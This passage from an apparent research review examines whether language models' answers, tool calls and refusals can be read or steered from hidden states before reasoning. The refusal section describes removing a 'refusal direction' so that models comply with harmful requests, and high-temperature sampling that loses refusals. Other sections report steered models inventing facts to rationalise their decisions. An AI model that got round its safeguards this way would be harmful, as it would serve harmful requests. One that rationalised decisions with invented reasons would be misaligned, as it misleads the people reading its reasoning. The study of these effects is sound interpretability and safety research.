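| Mistral-7B | Olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% |
| Mistral-7B | cn-k12 | 65.5% | 67.1% |

The probe beat BERT every time, but not by much. On average, the probe was 18 percentage points more accurate than guessing and BERT was 14 points more accurate, so most of what the probe could predict was predictable from the wording. With 1,000 test problems, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest gap may be noise.

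Nor does a correct prediction mean that the model already had the answer. Without a chain of thought, Llama solved only 9% of the AQuA problems, 18% of the olympiad problems and 26% of the school exercises, against 50% of each with one. Depending on the collection, it failed between 65% and 87% of the problems it had solved by reasoning when it had to do without. So the probe was mostly predicting the success of calculations that the model had yet to carry out. On the olympiad problems, a probe that read the finished solution did no better (75.9%) than the one that read only the prompt. If these probes were detecting whether a calculation had gone well, the finished solution ought to have helped. It looks more as if both were detecting how hard the problem was. (On AQuA, the finished solution did help, raising accuracy from 60% to 69%.)

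Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues have better evidence for a signal that goes beyond the wording. In six models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, they averaged the hidden states for trivia questions that a model answered correctly and subtracted the average for those it got wrong. A new question's score is its position along the resulting direction. On trivia, this direction did slightly worse than a text-only classifier that used embeddings, which are vectors that a separate OpenAI model computes to summarise a text. But on other subjects, the direction trained on trivia beat the best baseline, by 10 to 22 points of AUC (on a scale of 100) for the birth years of notable people and by 5 to 18 for naming the country of a city.

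A natural explanation is that the model represents how familiar it is with the subject. A model asked when Thabo Mbeki was born may represent how much information it has about him, which an outside classifier can't access. Familiarity would carry over from trivia to people and cities, but would be of little use for word problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the trivia direction did little better than chance. In models that sometimes answered "I don't know", the score also tracked when they gave that answer. These results fit a representation of familiarity and don't require the model to have worked out an answer.

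### Forecasts that reasoning rarely changes

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to forecast news events from a few retrieved articles. In the 8-billion-parameter version, probes at the end of the prompt predicted whether the forecast would be correct with an AUC of about 0.76. These probes pool the hidden states of many tokens instead of using only the last one. The probe that Sarfati and colleagues eventually adopted reads the model late in its reasoning and did no better, with an AUC of 0.756.

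Much of this may depend on what was in the articles. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when they mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time otherwise. Given the model's overall accuracy of 37%, a classifier using only whether the correct answer appeared in the prompt would reach an AUC of roughly 0.6 to 0.7. A probe isn't given the correct answer, but it could detect a close proxy, such as whether one candidate stands out.

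Sarfati and colleagues go further and argue, from a different experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, that forecasts are largely fixed before the reasoning begins. They forced the model to answer without reasoning by closing its reasoning block as soon as it opened. On the main test set, the forced answer matched the model's most common answer after free reasoning on 67% of questions. On two sets of newer questions, the figures were 64% and 56%. Reasoning improved accuracy on the main set by only 1.9 percentage points and corrected just 4% of wrong forced answers.

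This is good evidence that the model's most likely answer is often set before it reasons. But the answer is not "fixed" if that means every rollout ends the same way. In the smaller model, the share of rollouts that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30% as the sampling temperature rose, while accuracy barely changed.

### Problems where little is readable at first

For some tasks, the answer seems to be absent from the model's state when the prompt ends. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used small puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", in which every value is a single digit. They trained linear probes to read each value at every token and layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe anywhere in the prompt recovered the final answer 17% to 36% of the time, depending on the type of puzzle. Once the model was writing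 its reasoning, the best probe recovered it 95% to 100% of the time.

Even the low figures may overstate how much can be read from the prompt state. Kudo and colleagues tested nine models on one type of puzzle, and in five of them the best probe scored exactly 17.8%, which is what we would expect if it had learned only the most common digit. The high scores later on show that linear probes can read digits from these models when the digits are there. The models did begin some of the computation while reading the prompt. In the puzzle above, a probe in the prompt recovered B, which takes a single addition, about half the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of the time in the 32-billion-parameter version. The prompts included worked examples with every step written out, so the models had little need to compute anything in advance, and they might behave differently if they had to answer immediately.

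A model's decision to speak or stay silent can also form late. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), an assistant follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak up, for instance to correct a wrong date. Qwen3-8B reasoned before deciding. A probe before the reasoning predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, and a text-only baseline reached 0.631. The uncertainties overlap, so there is little sign that the hidden state held more information about the decision than the conversation text did. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976.

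Mendi and Bent also trained probes to tell which of five kinds of situation the conversation presented, such as a factual error or an undefined concept. These probes did best before the reasoning and got worse as it went on. So the model seems to encode the kind of gap early, but whether it will act on that gap seems to be determined only later. The late AUC calls for some caution, because by then the model has often written out its conclusion and a probe may be picking up that text.

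When they fine-tuned the same model to give its decision immediately, a probe at the end of the prompt reached 0.997. The set-up almost guarantees this, because the decision is now the next token. But the contrast shows that the same architecture may or may not have the decision ready before it responds, depending on training and on whether it reasons first.

How early a probe can predict a model's answer also depends on the difficulty of the question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict which of four options a reasoning model would finally choose. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Redux, which consists largely of recall questions, and on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. On the recall questions, the probes were accurate from the start of the reasoning. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1,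 the probe was at least 90% confident in one option throughout. On the science questions, the probes began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

Size had an effect as well. On MMLU-Redux, the answer was readable early in the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, but the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from it started near chance. What counts as an easy question depends on what the model already knows. (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, also probed for final answers at the last token before the reasoning, and Kudo and colleagues note that those probes struggled on a logical deduction task.)

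Boppana and colleagues' results also show that a probe can easily miss information. Ordinary linear probes on single tokens performed near chance on these tasks, at every layer and position. The probes that worked learned which tokens to use and combined their hidden states. A failed probe at the last prompt token is therefore weak evidence that the prompt's hidden states lack the answer, unless the same kind of probe succeeds elsewhere in the same model, as with Kudo's digits.

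### Preparation or by-product

In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal and colleagues tried to predict several later tokens from a single hidden state. The following year, Wu, Morris and Levine set out the two explanations already mentioned for why a hidden state might contain information about words that are still far off. Either the model prepares the information for later use (pre-caching), or the information is a by-product of predicting the next word (breadcrumbs).

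Training can favour a model that prepares, computing something at the end of a prompt just because it will be useful fifty words later. When a model in training mispredicts the fiftieth word of a text, training adjusts everything that contributed to the mistake, including computations at much earlier tokens that the fiftieth word's position drew on through attention. Wu and colleagues compared this with *myopic* training, which blocks the adjustments to earlier computations, so that the computation at each position is trained only to predict its own next word. If a myopic model's hidden states still contain information about later words, the cause can't be that training rewarded preparation.

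The prompt state can easily predict features of the response as a by-product of what the model represents for other purposes. To choose between opening a reply with "Yes" and opening it with "There are several reasons", a model has to represent what kind of question it faces, which also predicts how long the reply will be. To continue a story in the right tone, it has to represent the setting, which makes some animals more likely to appear than others. Dong and colleagues' rule that the first word must not give the attribute away excludes the most obvious cases but not these.

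A probe would give the same score whether the information is a by-product or was prepared for later positions. Knowing which is true would not establish whether the model uses the information, because later positions can draw on a by-product through attention, and a model might prepare information it never needs.

### Recognising a hard question

A probe that predicts success may rely only on a representation of how hard the question is. Lugoloobi and colleagues investigated this using about 4,000 problems from an American school mathematics competition. Each problem had a difficulty score based on how students had done, and they measured how often each model solved it. They then trained linear probes on the same pre-response hidden states to predict both the difficulty score and the model's success rate.

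The probes predicted the students' difficulty much better than the model's own success rate. Across two Qwen maths models and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort, the rank correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 for the students' difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. Because probes can predict the students' difficulty this well even though it is not a feature of the model's response, a good score for some feature of the response is not, by itself, a reason to think that the model has planned anything.

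The success probes picked up something about the particular model. They beat a baseline built on word frequencies, which reached 0.25 to 0.47, and in GPT-OSS-20B they predicted failures better than the students' difficulty scores did. But the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as that model's reasoning effort went from low to high. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this to mean that longer reasoning makes the success signal harder to read. However, they estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from only five rollouts per problem, and at high effort it solves more of the problems, which leaves less real variation to predict. A simpler explanation may therefore be that the best score any probe could get fell too.

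Predictions of length have the same weakness. GPT-OSS-20B writes longer chains of thought on problems that people find hard, including many that it solves reliably. A probe that detected only how hard a problem is for people would therefore predict how long the model will reason, even if nothing in the model represented the length. Such a probe shows only that the hidden state contains something that varies with length. To conclude that the model has set a length in advance, a researcher would at least have to show that the probe still predicts length among equally hard questions, and that changing the feature it detects changes how much the model writes.

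## Decoding and steering final answers and tool choices before reasoning

If a model uses the information that a probe reads, changing that information should change what the model does. Two studies from 2026 tested this for choices that a model outputs only after reasoning. Both teams found a direction in the hidden states at the pre-response position that predicted the later choice, then steered the model along it. Cox and colleagues studied answers to yes-or-no questions. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model calls an outside tool, such as a weather service, or replies in text.

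### Yes-or-no answers

Cox and colleagues used five small chat models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models answered four kinds of question:

- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima
- whether an action is socially acceptable
- whether a sentence about sport is plausible
- whether a conclusion follows from a short description, such as the order of three books on a shelf

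Each prompt included four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:", so the colon was the last prompt token. The answers were labelled A and B, and Cox and colleagues randomised which letter meant yes, so a probe for "yes" could not succeed by detecting a preference for one letter.

They built the probe from averages. For each layer, they took the hidden states at the colon for 500 training questions and computed

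v = (average h before "yes" answers) − (average h before "no" answers).

A new question's score is the cosine similarity between its hidden state and v, so a high score means the state points towards "yes". They tested the probes on another 500 questions and reported the AUC of the best layer. Choosing the layer by its test score inflates the AUC slightly, but not enough to matter when it is close to 1.

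They also tested how much the answers depended on the written reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 responses with correct answers. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and had the model finish the sentence "So the best answer is:". In the other, GPT-5 made small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer. In the table below, accuracies are averages over the five models and the other figures are ranges.

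| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, reasoning edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 78.4% | 79.6% | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social judgements | 0.99–1.00 | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 72.2% | 81.5% | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0–20% | 18–40% |

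The scores on the first two tasks are remarkable because Cox and colleagues sampled the responses at temperature 0.7, and a probe at the colon cannot predict differences that arise from later sampling. For the smaller Gemma model, the AUC on anachronisms was 0.997. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, an AUC that high means the model could have been equally likely to give either answer on at most about 8% of the questions. The prompt therefore nearly determined the answer, whichever reasoning the model sampled.

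Cox and colleagues did not compare their probes with a text-only baseline, and a reader who sees "Iwo Jima" and "iPhone" in one sentence can guess the correct answer. But the probe for the smallest Qwen model must also have predicted many of the model's mistakes. The model got only 67% of the anachronism questions right after reasoning, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that only detected anachronisms would have scored between 0.67 and 0.80, assuming half the sentences contained one. A text classifier trained on the model's answers might also predict some of the mistakes, if they follow from particular words.

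Cox and colleagues suggest that the probes did worse on logical deduction because the models worked out the answer during the reasoning, and they point out that reasoning helped most on this task. But reasoning raised average accuracy by between 9 and 10 points on both logical deduction and sports, and the sports probes did much better. Within logical deduction, the larger Gemma model gained most from reasoning (from 65% to 90%) and had the best probe, while the smaller one gained nothing and had the worst, which is the opposite of what their explanation predicts. At 62% accuracy, the smaller model may have given different answers from one run to the next, which would lower the best score any probe could get.

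### Removing and editing the reasoning

In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, removing the reasoning changed at most a fifth of the answers, so the models seldom needed written reasoning to give the same answers. But they could still have computed those answers after the colon, while processing the dots and "So the best answer is:", because they could attend to the whole question again at each of those tokens. On logical deduction, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its answer in all 50 cases, although the best probe at the colon had an AUC of only 0.69. Either the model computed the answer after the colon, or the answer was already present at the colon in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

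The opposite happened with the larger Gemma model on sports. The probe predicted its eventual answers from the hidden state at the colon with an AUC of 0.956, but 52% of those answers changed when the model had to answer at once, without reasoning.

The edited reasoning had a much larger effect, particularly on anachronisms. There the probes were nearly perfect and removing the reasoning changed few answers, but misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model. *The Last Word Often Wins* found that models given a finished chain of thought tend to copy the answer stated in it instead of retracing the steps. That can't explain these changes, because Cox and colleagues told GPT-5 to leave any statement of the answer out of the edited reasoning. They conclude that the models form an answer before reasoning but hold it "defeasibly", so contrary reasoning can overturn it.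 On the definition used here, such an answer is decodable at the pre-response position but not fixed there.

### Steering the answer

To test whether the direction v affects the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the model by changing h to h + αv at every token after the prompt, at the layer with the best probe. A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". They steered only on questions that the model had answered correctly, always towards the wrong answer, and increased the size of α in steps of 2 up to 20.

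These are large changes. Because v is the gap between the average "yes" state and the average "no" state, α = 1 would move a typical "no" state to about where a typical "yes" state lies. Setting α = 12 adds twelve times that gap at every token. Cox and colleagues print six steered responses, of which two used an α of 2, one used 6, and three used 12 or 14.

Large pushes can damage a model's ability to reason in any direction, and a model that is reduced to guessing on a yes-or-no question will change its answer half the time. For comparison, Cox and colleagues therefore picked a random direction r for each question, perpendicular to v and of equal length:

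r · v = 0 and |r| = |v|.

As α increased, the share of answers changed by these random pushes levelled off near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Pushes along v changed more answers than random pushes did for every model and task, and often changed more than half. The difference was largest in the biggest Gemma and Qwen models, mainly because random pushes affected them less. Both rates exclude responses without a readable answer, and such responses became common at high α.

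The perpendicular baseline makes it unlikely that the size of the intervention alone explains the effect, but it is weaker evidence about what v represents. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions probably has little to do with anything the model is computing, so almost any meaningful direction might have a larger effect.

### False premises and conclusions that don't follow

Cox and colleagues then had GPT-5-mini examine the reasoning in responses where steering had produced a wrong answer. Some contained a false statement that supported the wrong answer, which they call *confabulation*. For example, a steered model was told that a golfer named Mel had finished above one named Ada. It wrote that Ada had therefore finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada came first. In other responses, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow, which they call *non-entailment*.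 For example, a model was told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall. It repeated this, then answered that "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

They use these two failures to argue against two rival explanations of the steering results. One is that steering simply breaks the model's reasoning. Their reply is that a broken model would not select false premises that fit the steered answer, which takes some reasoning ability. This is persuasive for the confabulated responses, but they were a minority. In a random sample of 200 labelled responses, GPT-5-mini found 47 confabulations and 40 non-entailments. Another 108 had false premises as well as a conclusion that didn't follow, and some of these were gibberish. A damaged model could well write such text, and it became more common as the steering got stronger. (When GPT-5-mini labelled the same 200 again, 81.5% of the labels stayed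 the same.)

The other rival explanation is that steering changes the reasoning, which then produces the new answer. Cox and colleagues reply that in the non-entailment cases the answer changed even though the written premises did not support the new answer. So the effect can bypass the written reasoning, at least sometimes. But the confabulated cases, in which the model writes something false and then draws the conclusion that follows from it, fit the rival explanation, so steering may work through both routes.

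To find out what v represents, Cox and colleagues applied the matrix that turns hidden states into scores for words. The highest-scoring words for the "no" end of v included "impossible" in one task and "unacceptable" in another, though many others made no sense. The researchers suggest that v represents concepts such as implausibility, which lead to the answer, rather than a plan to say "no". This seems right, and it makes the finding less surprising, because a model that has just read about an iPhone at Iwo Jima may have detected that something is wrong with the sentence even if its answer is not yet decided.

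The results were much weaker in GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering. Probes trained on it did considerably worse than those for the other models on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC exceeded 0.9. Even on anachronisms, steering it had almost no more effect than steering along the perpendicular directions. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models work out more of their answers in the chain of thought and depend less on what they represent beforehand.

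Another possibility is that this kind of steering doesn't suit GPT-OSS-20B because it is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments for that reason. But Yap (2026) successfully steered a larger mixture-of-experts model in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, so the architecture does not rule out steering.

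### The decision to call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each prompt contained a user's request and usually some tool descriptions. In the test set When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information, or say that the tools can't help. They built a second test set from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), using both requests that an available tool can meet and requests that none can. They recorded whether each model called a tool after reasoning and trained linear probes to predict this from hidden states at nine positions, starting with the last prompt token.

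At that first position, the AUC was above 0.90 for both models on both test sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. It fell sharply about 5% of the way through the reasoning and rose back to almost 1 by the end. The first probe and the probe at the end of the reasoning predicted the same decision more than 80% of the time.

Esakkiraja and colleagues think the dip may reflect uncertainty that the reasoning introduces. The dip could also come from how they collected the hidden states. The last prompt token is the same for every request, whereas the token 5% of the way through the reasoning could be almost any word, and its hidden state contains a lot of information about that word and the next one. As with the dip Dong and colleagues found, a weaker signal at one token doesn't mean the model has lost the information.

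The high AUC before reasoning is hard to interpret without a text-only baseline. Some When2Call prompts list no tools at all, and the BFCL prompts come from two collections that differ in whether a suitable tool is available. A classifier that only matched words in the request to the tool descriptions might predict many of the decisions. When Mendi and Bent compared their probe for speaking up with a text-only baseline, the two performed similarly through most of the chain of thought.

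Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the model using the same method as Cox and colleagues, with a vector from the average "no call" state to the average "call" state at the last prompt token. They subtracted the vector to suppress calls on 100 new requests where the model normally called a tool, and added it to induce calls on another 100 where the model normally did not. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped at each of three steering strengths, with reasoning switched on.

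| Model | Test set | Strengths (α) | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 26%, 49% | 16%, 38%, 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 4, 8, 12 | 6%, 12%, 26% | 11%, 32%, 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 9%, 11% | 3%, 13%, 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 10, 20, 30 | 9%, 27%, 58% | 29%, 52%, 79% |

As a control, they steered with a direction of similar size that separates "true" from "false" answers in an unrelated logic task. This is a stricter test than a random direction because the model represents the difference between true and false. Steering with this direction flipped no decisions in either model on either test set, which suggests that few of the flips in the table are ordinary variation between runs.

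The table shows that steering along this direction can influence tool calls, but it takes a large push. At α = 4, four times the average gap between "call" and "no call" states, at most 16% of decisions flipped. If the prompt state's position along this direction decided whether the model called a tool, a push of about one gap should flip many decisions.

The flipped requests also seem to have been the less clear-cut ones. In all eight combinations of model, test set and steering direction, the requests that flipped at the highest strength were those on which the unsteered model had reasoned longer, usually by a wide margin. When Esakkiraja and colleagues suppressed Qwen's calls on When2Call, for instance, the requests that flipped had originally taken 537 tokens of reasoning on average, against 208 for those that did not. (A longer chain of thought also gives steering more tokens to act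 on, which may contribute.)

### Reasons for a steered tool call

A user asks Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Normally the model replies that it can't play music. When steered towards calling a tool, it reasons that the user may want to play the song, that the available function is the volume control, and that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100". It then makes that call.

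Esakkiraja and colleagues had two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sort the differences between normal and steered responses into six categories. The two models agreed on the category for 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen on When2Call. In 53 of these, Qwen invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. In the other 5, it noticed an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. Esakkiraja and colleagues describe this as rationalisation, in which the chain of thought justifies a decision that the steering changed.

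Such inventions are hard to avoid in this set-up. The researchers induced calls on requests where the model had otherwise made none, often because no tool fitted or some detail was missing. To reason its way to a call in those cases, the model almost has to invent something or ignore an obstacle. It is also unclear whether the decision or the bad reasoning came first. Steering may have settled the decision, which the model then justified in its chain of thought, or it may have led the model to write bad reasons that resulted in the call.

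Suppressing calls led to a different pattern, since a model can decline to call a tool without relying on false facts. In most of the flips on which the judges agreed, Qwen on When2Call hedged and re-examined the request at greater length, and GLM on BFCL visibly reversed its decision during its reasoning. Asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen normally calls a search tool straight away, and the probe put the probability of a call at 0.9992. When Qwen was steered, its reasoning raised the concern that the tool's description gave "New York, NY" as its example of a city. It reasoned for nearly three times as long and finally asked the user for the state.

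The same steering did not change the model's decision on a request for the weather in the Mexican state of Quintana Roo. The model reasoned at length about whether the tool accepted states, then called it anyway. Before the reasoning began, the probe had predicted a call with near certainty in both cases, so its confidence did not indicate which decision steering would change.

### Where the steering acted

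Both studies took their directions from the pre-response position, but neither tested the effect of changing only the hidden state there. Cox and colleagues left that state unchanged and added v at every token after the prompt, including those of the final answer. They acknowledge that part of the effect may come from pushing the model towards a particular answer while it writes that answer, and that stopping the steering before the answer would help to check this. They claim only that v influences the answer and is available before the reasoning, and they take no position on whether steering edits a decision that the model has already made.

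The steering results are, if anything, evidence that the answers were not fixed at the colon. Changes to later tokens often altered the answers, although the changes were large. This could not have happened if the state at the colon had fixed the answers.

Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the model while it processed the prompt and while it wrote, so their flip rates combine both effects. Steering during writing seems to have mattered, because steering flipped fewer decisions when they switched off Qwen's reasoning and it had to decide more or less at once. At the highest steering strength, the share of When2Call decisions that flipped fell from 49% to 18% when steering suppressed tool calls and from 62% to 29% when it induced them. On BFCL, the shares fell from 26% to 20% and from 53% to 27%. If steering worked by changing a decision made before the reasoning, there is no obvious reason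 why reasoning should make the model so much easier to steer. The effect more likely builds up over hundreds of steered tokens, though a direction computed with reasoning on may also work less well with it off.

Yap used Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B as an agent in 50 scenarios, with tools for running code, searching the web, handling files and asking the user for help. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were requests for help. Yap built a direction for autonomy from a probe and added it during prompt processing, writing, or both. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each version increased the use of tools other than asking the user.

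| When the steering acted (α = 2) | Increase in independent tool use | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt processing and writing | 1.01 | below 0.0001 |
| Prompt processing only | 0.61 | 0.002 |
| Writing only | 0.02 | 0.511 |

Yap concludes that this model decides whether to ask or act while it is processing the prompt. The contrast is clear, but with 50 scenarios per condition each effect has a standard error of about 0.2, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of steering during writing. The result also may not hold for other models, since Cox and colleagues changed many answers by steering only during writing. Three quarters of the layers in Yap's model use a running memory instead of ordinary attention, which may make early changes more persistent. Steering the whole prompt also doesn't isolate the effect of its last token.

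Another of Yap's results shows why researchers need to test probes by steering. Two probes on the same layer, one for eagerness to use tools and one for willingness to take risks, each explained about 79% of the variance in their targets. Steering along the tool-use direction made the model use more tools, but steering along the risk direction only made it ask the user less often, without doing anything else instead.

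Information about an answer may also lie earlier in the prompt. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* found that, in multiple-choice questions, models from three families represent whether each option seems correct at the option's last few tokens and the separator that follows. Steering along this "correctness" direction made the models invent reasoning for the option favoured by the steering, and this effect need not pass through the last prompt token. The paper found less invented reasoning on questions that need step-by-step mathematics, which is consistent with the weaker probe results on logical deduction.

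Changing only the last prompt token would be a cleaner test. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* and could flip whether Qwen3-8B called a tool. But they had switched reasoning off, so the decision was the next token. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines how a signal for the next token can look like a decision about a later answer.

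### A wrong answer that reasoning rarely repairs

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) studies a question in which a user wants to get a car washed 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo first noticed Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommending walking, then tested Qwen3-8B with five system prompts (instructions placed before the question) and with reasoning on or off. Of 210 responses, 194 recommended walking, 10 recommended driving and 6 made no clear recommendation. Under random sampling, 85% to 100% of answers were wrong in every condition, even when the system prompt mentioned that the car was parked in the user's driveway.

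Nine of the ten correct answers came with reasoning switched on, so reasoning did occasionally help the model answer correctly. It had seemed much more helpful in an earlier run with a limit of 1,024 tokens, where the rate of wrong answers with reasoning appeared to be as low as 45% under some system prompts. Jo read the transcripts and found that in many of the cases not counted as wrong, the model had reached the limit while still reasoning and never answered. The apparent benefit disappeared in a rerun with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

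Jo used an *activation oracle*, a language model that other researchers had trained to answer questions about hidden states, and did not steer the model or train a probe for this question. Jo gave the oracle hidden states from 22 rollouts and asked whether the model was going to say "walk" or "drive". On hidden states from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of the 22. On hidden states from unrelated prompts, such as recipes and arithmetic, it did so for only 4 of 23, so it had no general preference for "walk". On hidden states from the start of the assistant's turn, the site closest to the pre-response position, it answered "walk" for 6 of the 16 rollouts that ended in "walk". With numbers this small, the difference from the unrelated prompts could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.15).

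Jo also checked whether the oracle was just repeating nearby words. In eight cases the hidden states came from text that contained "drive" or "driving" but not "walk", and the oracle still answered "walk" in five of them. Its accuracy depended heavily on how the question was phrased. Jo tested this with hidden states that included the start of a written recommendation to walk, so the correct answer was already known. The oracle got 2 of 16 right when asked an open question about what the model would answer, and 11 of 16 when asked to choose between "walk" and "drive". If the oracle doesn't find a decision, that is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one, unless the same question works in cases where the answer is known.

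The rollouts that ended in "drive" are the hardest to explain. Just before the model recommended driving, the oracle answered "walk" in 5 of 6 cases, more often than in rollouts that ended in "walk" (10 of 16). Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning sometimes overrides it late. But a reading that doesn't distinguish the two outcomes even just before the model writes its answer is poor evidence of a decision. The oracle may instead have been detecting that the prompt describes a short trip, which usually favours walking. Jo's comparison with recipes and arithmetic can't rule this out. A better comparison would use other questions about short trips, including some that the model reliably answers with "drive".

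## Refusals at the boundary between prompt and response

A reasoning model can write several hundred tokens before making most choices. A chat model without a chain of thought has far fewer tokens in which to decide whether to refuse a request, because its first words usually either decline or start to help. Yamaguchi and colleagues infer that such a model must make this decision before it writes its first token. The network computes the probabilities for that token from the hidden state at the pre-response position, so refusal is the decision most likely to be found there.

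"Must" is slightly too strong, since a model could offer to help and decline a sentence later, but this rarely happens. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) examined 8,512 refusals written under greedy decoding by seven models, none of which used a chain of thought. Only 31 opened as if complying and declined later. Many refusals also open with the same words. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B began 87 of its 91 refusals with "I'm sorry, but I".

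This also makes refusal a less impressive example of planning. A probe that predicts it may only be predicting the next few words.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran the standard experiment in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, using 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its hidden states at the template tokens that follow the user's text. For each combination of layer and template token, they subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a candidate direction. They then tested the candidates on 64 further instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

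Adding the direction r to the hidden states at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing r made the models comply with many harmful requests that they would otherwise have refused.

The size of the change matters here. Arditi and colleagues added r once, which is the natural gap between harmful and harmless prompts. Cox and colleagues, and Esakkiraja and colleagues, often needed around ten times the corresponding gap to change an answer or a tool call. So the differences that real prompts produce along r seem large enough to control whether a chat model refuses. (The comparison is a little unfair, because Arditi and colleagues selected their direction for its effect on behaviour, whereas Cox and colleagues selected theirs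 for how well it predicted answers.)

Arditi and colleagues took the direction r from the end of the prompt and then intervened at every token, including those of the reply. Their results are strong evidence that the models use r somewhere between reading the request and finishing the refusal, but they don't show that the decision happens at the pre-response position.

The same operation works less well on reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed refusal directions for four of them, once from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and once from the chain of thought. Removing such a direction raised compliance less reliably than in chat models, and it typically lowered scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. The researchers conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models. The scores may also fall because a reasoning model writes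 far more tokens before it answers, so a small disturbance at each one has more chances to do damage. The less reliable effect on compliance is what we would expect if the reasoning helps determine whether the model refuses, as the researchers' repeated sampling suggests it does.

### Predicting a refusal from the last prompt token

Howard and colleagues wanted to let chat models write more varied text at high temperatures without losing their refusals. As part of this, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state of the last prompt token to predict whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding. They trained it on 1,000 prompts, half harmful and half benign, and used another 500, split the same way, to choose the layer. On those 500, the AUC was between 0.992 and 0.996 in all seven models. Choosing the layer on the same prompts inflates these scores a little, but it could not produce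 scores this high by luck.

Howard and colleagues also sampled ten replies to each of 2,650 prompts from three test sets, at several temperatures. The table covers the prompts that each model had refused under greedy decoding. The third column gives the range over the three test sets. The last two columns give the share of refused prompts that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten replies.

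| Model | Probe AUC | Refusals that survive at temperature 2 | Non-refusal in ten samples, temperature 1 | Non-refusal in ten samples, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.993 | 90–93% | 17% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.992 | 93–94% | 11% | 21% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.993 | 84–89% | 14% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.992 | 93–96% | 11% | 20% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.996 | 86–90% | 17% | 38% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.995 | 95–98% | 7% | 15% |
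| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 92% | 3% | 16% |

The near-perfect AUC and the lost refusals are compatible because the probe predicts only the greedy reply, not the sampled ones. For most of the refused prompts, all ten samples at temperature 1 were refusals too, so those refusals may be close to fixed. For the rest, the prompt only made a refusal likely. (Garbled replies also count as lost refusals in the third column. This matters mainly for Qwen3.8-27B, which wrote up to about 7% garbled replies on one set of prompts.)

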